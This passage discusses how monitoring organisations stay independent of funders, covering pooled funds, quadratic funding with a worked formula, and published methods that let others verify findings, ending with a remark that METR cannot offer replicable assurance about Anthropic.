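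Pooled funds collect money from several donors and let a separate board choose the grants, so no donor can easily punish a grantee for an unwelcome finding. They cannot protect grantees if all the donors cut back together. EU SEE's survey found that the groups with the most varied funding were hit hardest, which suggests that diversification is not a reliable safeguard. These were mostly medium-sized local organisations, which may partly explain the result.

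OONI and nine other projects are trying quadratic funding, which rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. In the standard formula, a project's target is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people who give $1 each produce a target of $10,000, while one person who gives $100 produces a target of $100. A matching fund pays the difference between the donations and the target, scaled down to the money available. The method makes small donors more important, but the matching fund still needs its own donors, which in this case are mainly cryptocurrency organisations. One person can also cheat by donating under several names.

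Publishing their methods has worked best for monitors, because others can then check their results. Citizen Lab and a French government agency both confirmed some of Amnesty's findings about Pegasus without having to trust its donors or ask whom it represented. METR cannot offer the same assurance about Anthropic, because the company can remove the evidence another team would need to repeat the work.
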